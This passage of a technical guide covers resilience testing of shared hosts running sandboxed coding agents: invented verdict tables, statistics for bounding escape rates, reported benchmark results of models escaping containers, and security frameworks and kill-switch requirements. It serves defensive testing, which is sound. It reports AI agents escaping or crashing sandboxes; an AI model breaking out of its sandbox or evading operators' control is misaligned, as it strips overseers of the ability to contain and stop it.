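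A ratio can mislead when the baseline is very small. A rise from 1 to 3 milliseconds triples the wait but is too small to matter to any agent, so it helps to require a minimum absolute increase as well before counting a failure. The 99th percentile can also mislead. At ten requests a second for three minutes, it excludes the 18 slowest requests, so a neighbour could freeze for almost two seconds and still pass. A separate limit on the longest wait detects such a freeze.

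### Verdicts on six coding agents

The readings below are invented for the six-agent host in the example plan, and each row shows the worst result from five runs. The imaginary operator allows a 99th-percentile latency of up to 60 milliseconds, 1.5 times the baseline of 40. The normal stop request must work within 30 seconds, a new sandbox must start within 10 seconds, and unaccounted work may use at most half a core.

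| Load | Effects outside the cgroup | Neighbours' latency | Normal stop | Left behind | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | 46 ms | Sandbox already dead | Nothing | Held | Pass |
| File cache | None | 120 ms | 3 s | Nothing | Held | Fails on neighbours |
| Crashes | 6 cores of unaccounted work | 55 ms | 4 s | Nothing | Held | Fails on containment |
| Processes | None | 52 ms | No response in 30 s | Nothing | Held | Fails on control |
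| Kill in mid-write | None | 41 ms | Sandbox already dead | One incomplete package | Held | Fails on recovery |
| Tool output | None | 43 ms | 2 s | Nothing | Marker text in the output | Fails on boundary |

New sandboxes started within 5 seconds in every run, and no log had a gap.

In the memory test, the agent's sandbox died within seconds, and the host passed.

In the file-cache test, the host stayed up, the kernel killed nothing and no neighbour's request failed. The host still fails the test because the neighbours' latency tripled. Both neighbours slowed down although only one uses the aggressor's image, so competition over shared files is an unlikely cause. Disk contention is more likely, since the plan sets no limit on disk traffic. The operator can set `io.max` to limit it and run the load again. The operator could also accept a latency of 120 milliseconds and record a wider margin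 for later tests, but this run remains a failure.

In the crash test, by contrast, the neighbours stayed within their margin, but only because the host had idle cores to handle the crash reporter's work. If the host had been busier, the same crashes would have slowed them, so containment needs a separate verdict.

In the process test, the harness tried to stop the sandbox by running a command inside it, but the kernel blocked the command because the sandbox was at its process limit. The backup program on the host then killed the cgroup immediately. The operator never lost control entirely, but an unattended harness that relied on the normal method would have been unable to stop the sandbox. The fix is to send the stop request from outside the sandbox.

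One of the 50 mid-write kills left an incomplete package in a shared cache, where another agent could have installed it later. The tool-output test would have counted as a pass if it had checked only availability, because nothing slowed down, but the harness sent the agent an error report that included text from the management service's files.

### Ordinary work under the same limits

A pass also requires that agents can finish ordinary tasks under the limits used in the test. Otherwise, an operator could pass all five verdicts by giving each agent 64 MB of memory and ten processes, which is too little for useful work.

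The example plan includes ten batches of ordinary work by six agents, or 60 tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one task ends in an OOM kill because its test suite needed 4.3 GiB. The kill rate is then 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to about 9%. That interval includes 5.8%, the infrastructure error rate of Anthropic's strictest configuration, which was clearly too tight. Sixty tasks are therefore too few to tell whether this host's limits are comfortable or nearly as tight as Anthropic's strictest ones, and the operator should keep counting such kills in production.

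### One crash, two scores

When an agent crashes its sandbox, Marchand and colleagues count the attempt as a failed escape. They argue that a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark of escape skills.

In a resilience test, the same crash may count as the sandbox's failure, depending on what crashed. If only the agent's shell died, the sandbox contained the failure. If the kernel under the container died, every other agent on a shared host would have gone down with it, so the host fails the test. Dinaburg counted his frozen computer as an escape, but SandboxEscapeBench would have recorded a failed escape, and a resilience test would have recorded the loss of the host.

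Whether a crash ends the agent's ability to act also depends on the harness. If the harness automatically replaces a crashed sandbox and nobody reads the alerts, a crash only delays the agent by a few seconds and gives it another attempt.

Crashes also make escape rates harder to interpret, because they cut short runs that might have ended in an escape. Mythos Preview's success rate was 84% with crashed attempts counted as failures, and would be 100% without them. Excluding them can also bias the rate, because agents mostly caused crashes while attacking the kernel or the runtime. Those attempts may have been closer to success than the average attempt, or the attacks may only have been able to crash the machine.

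The safest course is to report three counts: runs with an escape, runs that crashed, and runs that used their full budget without an escape or a crash. Readers can then apply whichever pass rule suits their question.

### How many runs are enough?

Scripted loads test fixed limits, and five runs usually agree. Agent-driven runs vary much more, and a handful of clean runs establishes little.

Marchand and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion. When an event never happens in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). For five runs without an escape, that is 43%.

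For large numbers of runs, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the escape rate. If an agent escapes with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no escape in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so the upper bound after 300 runs without an escape is about 1%.

| Runs without an escape | Wilson upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
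| 5 | 43% | 60% (too few runs for the rule) |
| 10 | 28% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1% |

The methods differ slightly at 300 runs because the Wilson interval is two-sided, while the rule of three puts its whole 5% error on one side. The ten adversarial runs in the example plan can only show that the escape rate is probably below 28%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 one-hour runs, or twelve and a half days on one copy of the host.

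The bound is on the escape rate per run. At a true rate of 1%, an operator who starts 1,000 comparable runs a day would see about ten escapes a day, so even 300 clean runs give little assurance for a large service facing hostile instructions. Similarly, if an interference fault appears in one run in five, a test of five runs has a 33% chance of missing it.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of an escape. Restoring the copy before every run helps, but the runs may still resemble each other. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten sets of instructions, each repeated 30 times, and the results within a set have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 runs then provide about as much information as 44 independent runs, since 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%. If no run ends in an escape, the tester can't estimate the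 correlation from the results and has to assume a value.

Crashed runs also weaken the bound. If 60 of the 300 runs crashed, the agent had its full chance to escape in only 240. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the escape rate, provided the crashes were unrelated to how close the agent was to escaping. If every crashed run would have ended in an escape, the rate would be 20%.

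More runs don't reveal weaknesses that the runs never exercise. Three hundred attempts in a sandbox without a GPU provide no information about the GPU driver. If the model tries the same few routes every time, the runs test only those routes. The token budget also limits what a result shows. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a budget such as 100,000 tokens doesn't rule out a vulnerability, because success against a single weakness doesn't necessarily rise smoothly with the budget.

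### What published frameworks require

Several frameworks contain requirements for resource limits or isolation, but they leave the margins for a test like this one to the operator.

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, comes closest to a numerical threshold. It rates a sandbox on seven layers of defence, including isolation and resource limits, and gives each layer a strength from 0 to 4:

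| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement |
| 1 | The sandboxed process can ignore or bypass the restriction |
| 2 | The process can't bypass the restriction, but the operator can change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the restriction and nobody can weaken it during the session |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

The taxonomy counts denial of service as "addressed" when isolation and resource limits both score at least 2, based on the mechanisms a product has rather than how it behaves under load. A plain container scores 2 for isolation and cgroup limits score 3, so a container with cgroup limits qualifies. The container in Gao and colleagues' crash test would have qualified too, although its neighbour lost about 95% of its benchmark score. A time limit on sessions also scores 2, so a container with a one-hour limit and no process limit would count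 as protected against a fork bomb that needs less than a second.

The taxonomy is still useful for finding missing limits. When announcing *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds gave a product called Leash a 0 for resource limits because it had none. The project also provides a probe that checks a sandbox's restrictions from inside without doing damage. An operator can run it after every change to detect settings that have drifted, but the probe can't measure a neighbour's latency.

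TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the strength scale but notes that nearly all the product scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests. It adds that no layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as a kill switch. The control and recovery verdicts partly fill that gap.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of testable requirements from a non-profit organisation for software security. It sorts them into three levels, from essential controls to those for critical systems. A draft of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, contains several that match the verdicts:

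| Draft requirement | Level | Related verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce and log limits on each tool's processor time, memory, disk, network traffic and running time | 1 | Containment |
| End a tool's execution when it exceeds a quota or timeout | 1 | Containment |
| Isolate agents that belong to different tenants or security domains | 1 | Boundary |
| Test runaway loops, exhausted budgets and partial failures, and confirm safe termination and a consistent state | 3 | Control and recovery |
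| Be able to halt all agents, or selected ones, within a time set in advance, and prevent new ones from starting | 3 | Control |

Setting `pids.max` and `memory.high` isn't enough to meet the requirement to end a tool that exceeds its quota, because neither limit ends a process. A harness would also have to detect when a tool reaches either limit and end the command.

The draft gives no figures for any of these, and the operator chooses the time allowed for the shutdown. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2, but the two requirements closest to a resilience test are at level 3, so an operator could follow that advice without ever testing a runaway agent. Version 1.0 of the standard renumbered and reworded some of the draft's requirements, so citations of a requirement should give the version.

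The US standards institute NIST covers denial of service and process isolation in its catalogue of security controls, under SC-5 and SC-39. The US Defense Department's guide for container platforms turns such controls into specific checks. Its rule on denial of service, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-233222* (2025), requires the platform to protect against attacks or limit their effects with "organization-defined security safeguards", so the operator chooses them. A related rule in STIG Viewer's *V-233229* (2025) mentions limits on each container's memory and processor use, but the check is only a configuration review. Two hosts with identical settings would get the same result even if one had a crash reporter that slowed every other container.

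Open Security Architecture's *SP-047*, which gives design advice for AI agents, interprets SC-39 to mean that a compromised agent session must not access another session's memory, files or network connections. This corresponds to the boundary verdict. A system would still meet this requirement if a neighbouring session's latency tripled, because no session would have accessed another's resources.

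According to Marchand and colleagues' summary, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's container guidance concerns what kind of boundary to build. An operator could follow its advice to use virtual machines and still fail a test of whether one agent can affect others, because the virtual machines share the host's disk.

### When to test again

A verdict applies to the host as the tester found it. Some changes invalidate only part of the result:

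| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or runtime | Limits may behave differently, and flaws may appear or disappear | All scripted loads and escape checks |
| Configuration | A new mount or privilege can open a boundary, and a new limit can change which one fires first | All scripted loads and escape checks, plus positive controls if limits changed |
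| Number of agents per host | The limits may add up to more than the host has | Baseline and all scripted loads, with the new number of agents |
| Model | It may find different routes or need more memory for ordinary work | Agent-driven runs, both adversarial and ordinary |
| Token budget | The agent has more time to find an escape or cause a crash | Adversarial runs at the new budget |

An added agent is easy to overlook because the existing sandboxes don't change. On the example host, a seventh agent would raise the total memory limit from 24 to 28 GiB. That exceeds the 26 GiB reserved for agents, so one agent's memory use could get another agent killed.

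A new model needs its own runs even if it isn't generally known for being very capable, because skills don't always improve from one version to the next. For example, GPT-5.2 escaped less often than GPT-5. The scripted loads don't depend on the model, so their results remain valid.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. A year is a long time for agents, since Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in less than five months. A newly published flaw can also invalidate a boundary verdict even if nothing on the host has changed, so the version checks need to run whenever a security notice appears for the kernel, runtime or hypervisor.
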